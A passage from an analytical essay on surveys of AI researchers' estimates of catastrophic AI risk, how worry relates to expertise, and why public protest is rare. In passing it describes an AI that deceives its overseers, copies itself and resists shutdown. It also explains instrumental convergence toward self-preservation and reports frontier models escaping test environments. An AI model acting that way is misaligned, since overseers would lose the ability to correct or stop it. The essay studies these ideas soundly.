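# AI researchers' worry about catastrophic risk, how it relates to what they know, and why few people protest

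## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. People who take it seriously see several ways it could happen. Someone might use a powerful model to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure. A system with enough autonomy might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Or AI might improve AI faster than people can follow, until nobody can control the result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls all of these "doom".

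Researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some think the danger is comparable to nuclear war. Others, as the magazine New Humanist reported in its winter 2025 issue, dismiss the debate as melodrama, and critics complain that it distracts from job losses and environmental damage. Two claims often appear together. The first is that the researchers who worry most about catastrophe are also the best informed. The second is that the public has not mobilised (marched, petitioned, struck, donated or organised in large numbers) because it lacks what those researchers know. Together, the claims suggest that knowledge produces alarm, that alarm produces protest, and that a lack of protest is a sign of ignorance. This account could easily be only partly right.

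### Where the claims came from

The best-known public expression of expert worry is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it does with other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, by its count the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pandemic, climate and nuclear scientists also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most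 severe risks, and hoped a short statement would open up discussion.

The sentence is so short that it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could sign it, and so could someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain. The list of signatories shows that eminent researchers worry, but it cannot show that worry grows with knowledge, because it leaves out everyone who read the sentence and declined to sign, and how much they knew.

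Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made that stronger claim on social media, writing that "people who understand AI well are more worried than people who understand it poorly". A reader on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about AI risk for well over a decade, quoted him under the heading *Is this true?* and asked for evidence. The reader had seen the claim before, but never any direct data for it.

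Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, had long asked each other why so few outsiders shared their concern about AI risk. In *Why hasn't there been any significant AI protest*, sammyboiz (2024) raised the question of protest on the movement's online forum, and found the lack of it odd because many people online already knew an alarming figure for extinction risk. If they did, ignorance of the figure could not explain why they weren't protesting. In the replies, Geoffrey Miller suspected the reason was that effective altruists prize intellectual rigour and avoid causes that look partisan. Another contributor thought that a protest by effective altruists alone would be tiny, and that a large one would need allies whom the movement had tended to antagonise.

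By June 2025 the complaint had spread beyond the forums. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a writer from Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, said of AI that "there is no movement holding it to account". (Protests have happened since, including a London march that Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described in early 2026.) The article listed five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. The first depends partly on knowledge, because people can hardly share a grievance about a danger they have never heard of, and the writer thought AI's risks felt too abstract to most people. But on this account, even a perfectly informed public might not protest if it had no money, no leader and no triggering event.

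### The five parts of the argument

The two claims together amount to five statements:

- (a) Among AI researchers, worry about catastrophe rises with knowledge.
- (b) The knowledge causes the worry.
- (c) The worry is therefore more likely to be correct.
- (d) The public knows less, and so worries less.
- (e) This is why the public does not mobilise.

Each of these can be true even if the next is false. For example, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses a survey of AI experts to argue for the pattern in (a), then leans towards the cause in (b), suggesting that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement". (Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.) But the same pattern would appear if people who already feared AI sought out the safety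 literature and learned its vocabulary.

It would also appear through a selection effect, a pattern caused by who joins a group rather than by what its members learn. A commenter in the *Is this true?* thread raised this problem. Some people took up machine learning, which is building systems that learn from data, because LessWrong had already persuaded them that AI was dangerous, so a fair test needs researchers who reached the same conclusion without the forum's help. The commenter also claimed that worried people and LessWrong readers overlap completely, which is hard to reconcile with a list of signatories that includes a former president of Estonia.

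Knowledge may have little to do with the disagreement. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), attributes it to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. The essay finds the cynical explanation, that the worried want publicity and the sceptics want money, too glib, because many worried people have given up fortunes and the sceptics have every interest in staying alive. If the essay is right, a sceptic could learn all the safety vocabulary and remain a sceptic. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a New Scientist piece by an AI researcher, lends more support to the first claim. Its author had assumed that colleagues had good reasons to be calm, but decided after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical. AI had disappointed people several times, so most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they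 succeeded. If so, the calm of many experts is little evidence about the risk, though this would not show that the worried experts are right.

That is the gap between (b) and (c). Even if reading about AI safety makes researchers worry, we need some further reason to think the arguments they read are sound, such as evidence that these readers are good judges of such arguments or that events have borne the arguments out. A student who reads only one school of economists will usually come to believe more of its doctrines, whether or not the school is correct.

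Statement (d) concerns a different group, the public, and has two parts. Hardly anyone would dispute the first, that the public knows less about AI than AI researchers do. The second, that the public therefore worries less, is less certain, because people can fear what they do not understand, sometimes because they trust an expert who is afraid. It is also unclear which knowledge the public lacks. The arguments for catastrophic risk take some time to absorb, but people can learn from a headline that prominent researchers are worried.

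The last statement is an example of what science communication researchers call the knowledge-deficit explanation, the view that people fail to act on a risk because they lack the facts that experts have. *Science in Society* (2004) confirmed that knowledge is important to people's attitudes towards science, but treated the deficit model as too simple. Simis and co-authors (2016) argued that scientists still believe in the model partly because their training leads them to expect the public to process information rationally, and because many graduate science programmes don't teach public communication. Some caution is therefore in order when a researcher blames public silence on ignorance, though the researcher may still be right.

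A remark by the activist Holly Elmore counts directly against (e). Elmore runs the American branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she explained the small size of PauseAI's protests by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". This is an organiser's impression, not a measurement. But if she is right, the knowledge does not lead the people who have it to protest.

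The whole story is true only if all five statements are, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each statement an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, should give the whole story about a one-in-three chance. But later statements can still be true if an earlier one is false. For example, the public could be too ill-informed to worry or march even if the researchers' worry were mistaken.

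### Three kinds of expertise

In this debate, "best informed" could refer to at least three kinds of competence. Machine-learning expertise is skill in building and studying AI systems. Safety expertise is familiarity with research on whether advanced AI will stay under human control. Forecasting skill is a measured record of assigning accurate probabilities to future events.

Two ideas from the safety literature come up repeatedly when researchers try to measure safety expertise. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to run a warehouse would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. If they are capable enough to plan around these facts, both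 have a reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, although nobody gave them those aims. New Humanist describes the worrying possibility that humans might be useful as resources, in the way as obstacles, or both.

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Developers currently shape AI systems partly by having people judge the output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. It fails when they can't, as when a manager who can't read code has to review a program. Some proposals use a second AI system to point out errors in the first one's work, and others break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Someone who expects such methods to succeed can accept instrumental convergence without being very worried about catastrophic risk.

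Measuring forecasting skill requires a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 on that question if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

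Lena, an invented researcher, has spent fifteen years designing training methods for image recognition, and her colleagues teach from her papers. She has never read any safety research and first meets the term "instrumental convergence" in a questionnaire. At weekends she enters forecasting contests on elections and epidemics, where she averages 0.12 over several hundred questions. She thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Her machine-learning expertise and forecasting record are excellent, but she has almost no safety expertise. She will therefore count as a well-informed sceptic in a study that ranks people by publications, and as an uninformed one in a study that ranks them by safety vocabulary.

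Neither label is enough to judge how much weight her opinion deserves. Skill at building AI does not guarantee skill at estimating its dangers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Field quotes, compares this to ordinary software, where a developer "is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most researchers who answer surveys about AI risk are "performing a careful risk analysis". Lena's contest results are some evidence of her judgment, but the questions resolved within months and none resembled human extinction. Safety expertise is also hard to use as a measure, because few people spend years on a literature whose premises they reject, so a high score may partly reflect that someone already agreed with those premises.

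### What a p(doom) figure means

Researchers often express their worry as a "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The term is less standardised than it looks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. That paper's definition can cover human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity (people survive but lose control of their future for good) or the collapse of civilisation. New Humanist uses the term more narrowly, for the chance that superintelligence wipes humanity out. One person could consistently hold a low p(doom) in the narrow sense and a high one in the broad sense.

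Estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. Hinton's, as New Humanist reports it, covers the next thirty years and is conditional on governments not regulating AI strongly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives no deadline for his estimate of the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that someone does. Her overall probability of disaster from superintelligence this century is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. She could truthfully report either 20% or 10%, so comparing estimates without checking their conditions can be misleading.

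A researcher and a member of the public can also mean quite different things by the same number. When warnings from laboratory staff spread widely in September 2026, Axios observed that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody outside would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

### Believing, worrying, ranking and acting

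Arguments about the public often fail to distinguish four states: believing that a risk exists, worrying about it, ranking it high among the things one thinks about or votes on (which political scientists call salience), and acting on it. Someone who lives on a fault line may believe that a large earthquake will come and feel uneasy about it, yet vote on rents and schools and never attend a meeting about building codes. Asking her only about belief would miss how little she prioritizes or acts on the risk, while looking only at meeting attendance would suggest that she doesn't care.

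People who want more public pressure on AI companies disagree about what stops the public from acting. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that most people already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't consider the issue important enough. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that the task was less to convince people than to tell them they had a voice in a democracy. Both are campaigning, so their confidence that the public already agrees with them deserves some scepticism. But evidence can test their explanations against the knowledge-deficit one. If 80,000 Hours is right, more facts about the danger will achieve little unless they also make AI a higher priority for people. If Trazzi is right, the useful information is how to influence a legislator, which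 people could act on without learning anything more about AI.

People also take action over AI for different reasons. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, describes American community groups that organise against data centres because they fear for their water supply and electricity bills. AI is the reason these data centres are being built, but few of the people opposing them are protesting about extinction, so anyone who counts "AI protests" has to decide whether to include them.

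## What AI researchers as a group say in large surveys

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18% and the median was 10%. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Because they cover researchers in general, they are a baseline for checking the claim that the best-informed researchers worry more than the rest.

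According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. The recipients had published in 2023 in one of six leading outlets for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The previous survey had 2,778 respondents, so AI Impacts can't be right to call this one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, as it does in its notice of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

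AI Impacts asked the question with three slightly different wordings. Across all three, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A minority with very high estimates pulls the average well above the median. So worry is common among these researchers, but the typical respondent thinks a catastrophe on this scale probably won't happen.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

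AI Impacts writes individually to every author it can find at the chosen venues, whereas a survey that anyone can join tends to attract people with strong opinions. As Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation does not mention risk. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also pays participants about $50 each and sends many reminders, which gives people who are only mildly interested a reason to take part. Before each survey, test subjects answer the questions while thinking aloud, so the organisers can check whether people understand them.

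The survey then randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions. The broad version of the extinction question covers "future AI advances" in general. A loss-of-control version covers only extinction or disempowerment that results from people's inability to control advanced AI, and a hundred-year version adds a deadline. If two large groups give clearly different answers, the wording is very probably the cause, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Every respondent also estimates the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example.

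AI Impacts ran earlier waves of the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with almost identical questions. The survey also asks when researchers expect high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. In the table below, the medians up to 2023 come from the FAQ, the numbers of respondents from the notice, and the rest from Portfolio.

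| Wave | Researchers | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% (broad wording) | 2042 |

The median for the broad wording doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%. Researchers probably did become more worried, but not twice as worried. Much of the increase could come from people's habit of answering in round numbers. If most people near the middle choose either 5% or 10%, the median stays at 5% until just over half the sample answers 10% or more, and then it jumps. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question. By the end of 2024 the share was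 51%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) takes the 2023 mean, which covers the 1,321 people who saw the broad wording, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 wave.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a lower figure from a separate survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for instance by causing extinction. Because the surveys differ, no single number, including 10%, can be treated as the profession's settled opinion.

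### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) seems to show the opposite. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", describes how the team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

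But the question can't support that conclusion. A researcher might be almost certain that fake videos will distort elections within a few years, and also think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. Asked what worries her most, she may well say fake videos, because they are close, likely and already familiar, and this wouldn't contradict her estimate for extinction. All the UCL respondents could have put the chance of extinction at 10%, and the team could still have found that 3% ranked it first among their worries.

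AI Impacts found much the same order of concerns. It gave its 2024 respondents a list of scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. According to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The share was around 70% for dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, for authoritarian control and for growing inequality, and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 10%.

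The share of researchers who seem worried therefore depends heavily on the question. Only 3% name existential risk as their top concern without prompting, while close to half rate misaligned AI as a serious concern when it appears on a list, and just over half give a probability of 10% or more when asked for one. An open question shows what researchers think of first, whereas asking for a probability shows what they believe, even if they rarely think about the subject.

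Both methods have weaknesses. An open question misses any worry that comes second, and a request for a probability can lead people to give a number when they had no estimate before being asked. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050, some said too little was known to estimate it. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, while three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%. The newspaper's question, like that of AI Impacts, counted a permanent and severe loss of human control as well as extinction. A median of these answers would not show how widely they differed or that some people declined to give a number.

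Grace also thinks the UCL survey had weaker methods. She writes in the FAQ that its response rate was 4%, that its organisers chose the survey population in a way outsiders can't check, and that they apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. She is judging a rival survey, and her last complaint is weaker because AI Impacts itself later removed 23% of its 2024 responses, although it did so because it had invited those people by mistake. Still, better sampling would not have closed the gap between 3% and 51%, because the two teams asked about different things.

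### Whether researchers want to slow down

Many AI researchers who see a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment do not want AI development to slow down. AI Impacts asked its 2024 respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic over the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about research, with 72% wanting more or much more work on AI safety.

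Some of those who favour speed may think AI will prevent more disasters than it causes. In the 2023 wave, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but AI Impacts found that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The wording affects this result too. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. Someone happy with the current pace could easily reject "as quickly as possible", so the four in ten may not all want to slow down.

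On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. This description matches a poll that Cybernews, an online publication, carried out between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of the researchers who answered said companies should slow frontier development, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups add up to 54.9%.

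All 103 participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. About 44% came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. The majority for slowing or stopping was only about 56 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen participants at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be below half.

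The rest of the poll looks fairly similar to the larger surveys. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, compared with 51% in the AI Impacts survey. Asked for the biggest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

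Researchers may have changed their minds between December 2024, when 34% wanted a slower pace, and October 2026, when 55% did. The October poll, by Cybernews, came soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. But Cybernews also offered a halt as an answer, asked only about frontier systems, and reached a small and different group of people. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

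### What the wording does to the answers

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey may have had very different outcomes in mind, which is one of the most serious reasons to doubt its figures. The broad wording covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without describing how either would happen. One respondent may picture a virus that kills everyone, and another a world in which people live comfortably but machines make every important decision.

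Grace concedes this in the FAQ. AI Impacts chose the wording to include outcomes that would effectively be the end for humanity even if some people survived, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% is for literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. People soon drop the distinction when they repeat the figure. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, gave the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", although the researchers' 10% also covered outcomes that some people survive.

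Respondents also seem not to hold precise probabilities. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the broad wording but 10% for one of the two narrower wordings. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broad one, because if AI wipes out humanity because people lose control of it, or does so within a hundred years, it has still wiped out humanity. The higher median for the narrower wording is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded rather than by its content.

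The answers on timing are even harder to reconcile. AI Impacts asks when high-level machine intelligence will arrive and when labour could be fully automated, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, gives a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 45 years and all jobs within 122 years. In the 2024 wave the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The gap is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large but suspect that differences in definitions and phrasing contribute.

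Some of the uncertainty in these dates also comes from the analysis. For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The extinction figures do not have this problem because respondents state the probability directly.

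The format of an answer can affect estimates far more than a few words do. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, who first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw a different prompt. Researchers who type "5%" might therefore mean something closer to "hardly at all". Grace replies that a person with a tiny probability in mind would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that the many answers of 10% and above would make no sense if this were true. She adds that she knows of only one such result. Her points make it unlikely that everyone's 5% is really a tiny fraction of a percent. But the examples of rare events may have lowered people's answers, just as a box marked "%" raises them, and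 it isn't clear which format better reflects what they believe.

AI Impacts generally deals with framing effects by asking the question in several ways and publishing all the results. Every version in every wave has had a median of at least 5%, so the finding that researchers don't treat the risk as negligible doesn't depend on one choice of words. The exact number does vary with the wording, and Grace writes that the forecasts are rough estimates and probably not reliable. She gives two reasons for asking for them anyway. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey refutes that whether or not the forecasts are accurate. Also, governments that decide how fast to let AI develop are already relying on some guess about the future, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the field.

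### Who answers, and who does not

When AI Impacts released the 2023 results, a reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that only 15% of the people contacted had answered. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, and that those people may not have opened the survey. This would be non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

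Nonresponse can cause a large error. Suppose half of the researchers who answer a survey put the risk at 10% or more, but only a quarter of those who don't answer would. At a response rate of 10%, the true share is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 25%, or 27.5%. A headline saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk would then be badly wrong, although more than a quarter of them would still hold that view.

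Grace gives several reasons in the FAQ to think the bias is much smaller than this. The invitation does not reveal that the survey is about risk. Only about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and they can see just three pages, only the last of which mentions extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so mentions of extinction evidently did not drive many away. AI safety specialists are probably more eager than others to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI.

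This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried enthusiasts choosing to take part. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a self-selected audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before anyone had spoken, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. The question was slightly different and was asked more than two years later, but the AI Impacts sample plainly isn't a crowd of that kind.

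The replies are weaker against the opposite possibility, that dismissive researchers stay away. Someone who never starts the survey, because they recognise AI Impacts and think its questions silly, won't be counted among the people who drop out halfway. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested to her that they might make up about a tenth of non-respondents. In 2024 she added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Twelve did, which is too few out of thousands to settle the matter. Two of them said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Most of Grace's other checks use data from 2023, and the response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%.

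Response rates also varied with researchers' backgrounds, though this may not have raised the figures. In 2023 women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to answer, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. If more of them had answered, the profession would probably have looked more worried.

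Critics also question the organisers' motives. Scientific American discussed the 2023 survey together with effective altruism, which has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. If the survey's funders share that focus, AI Impacts might want to find that researchers are worried. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, and that it would be bizarre to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias to please the donors. This is a persuasive reply to the charge of rigging, but a weaker one to the milder complaint that a person's interests affect which questions she thinks are worth asking. However, half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

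AI Impacts finds people through their publications, but the companies that build the most advanced models now publish less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that the organisers expect their sample to contain too few of these companies' researchers. They have no real remedy for this. The missing answers could move the figures in either direction, because these researchers see the most capable systems before anyone else but also earn their living from them. The problem is worse because the data are old. The latest respondents answered in December 2024, long before the incidents that TVW describes, in which frontier models broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. If "best informed" means having worked with the most powerful systems, the survey largely misses the best-informed researchers.

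## Surveys that measure both knowledge and worry

Field measured both knowledge and worry in 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that the best-informed researchers worry most. But the link is weak, and about seven people may account for half of it. It also holds only for knowledge of AI safety, since the most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about machine learning.

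### Who answered and what they knew

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a conference that AI Impacts also recruits from. Around 100 were doctoral students in machine learning, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey and which Field was taking part in.

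AI Impacts keeps risk out of its invitations, but Field's consent form told people the questions would cover AI safety, so anyone who thought the subject silly could leave before answering. Field accepts that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

To measure knowledge, Field asked participants how familiar they were with eight terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from machine learning:

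- machine learning algorithms
- logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome
- empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples
- Markov random fields, which represent how neighbouring variables, such as the pixels in an image, depend on each other

The other four came from AI safety: the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. The last is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to reflect.

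Participants knew the safety terms much less well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Academics were even less familiar with the last three.

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Since 63% had at most heard of the term, the other 37% knew it at least a little, so the share who had heard of it must be at least 37%.

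Another weakness of the test is that participants rated their own knowledge, and Field didn't check whether they could explain any of the terms. Some may have overstated what they knew, and others may have known an idea without knowing its name. For example, 43% of these experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, although people who train neural networks do it routinely. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37% knew the term even a little. So a low score on the safety terms may partly reflect which papers someone reads rather than which ideas they know.

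### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

To measure worry, Field asked participants to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the nine most common objections in 42 interviews about AI risk that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the interviewees' main objections. In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

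The table gives the share of participants who agreed with each statement before they read anything, and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
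| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
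| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who expected AIs to remain tools without goals were also more likely to think the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. People with the opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect AIs to develop self-preservation drives and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They also knew more safety theory and were less likely to be engineers, while the "tool" group wanted AGI sooner.

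Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, but correlated answers can't establish that. Height and weight are correlated too, and people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. The experts may instead range from relaxed to alarmed, with many in between. Since 43% thought that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both, and they don't fit either worldview. The two opinions are compatible, since someone might find Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe absurd and still think a 5% chance deserves attention.

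### Seven safety researchers

The safety researchers differ sharply from everyone else in the table, but there are very few of them. Field reports that 66.3% of participants were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages can't all come from whole numbers of people out of 111, but they match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so it seems that only seven of the eight rated the statements. Field doesn't state these counts, but does report that 87 people reached the final third of the survey, which is close to the total of 86.

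With only seven safety researchers, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the group's average by 0.57 points. Safety researchers and academics still differ by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. It is less clear whether seven people, mostly from a single fellowship, represent safety researchers in general.

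Safety vocabulary also doesn't seem to be the main thing that separates the professions in the table. They nearly agree on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, with averages of 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36, yet this is where we'd expect the largest gap from safety researchers if people were sceptical because they hadn't met the idea of instrumental convergence. The professions differ much more on whether AGI is too far away to worry about and whether existing methods can produce it. The second is a question about machine learning, on which academics and engineers could reasonably claim to be better informed. So perhaps many of the sceptics accept that a very advanced AI would be hard to control, but don't expect anyone to build one soon.

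Industry participants were a little more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but there were only 14 of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The industry group disagreed more than any other group, including the safety researchers, with the claim that safety work wastes time.

### How strong the link is

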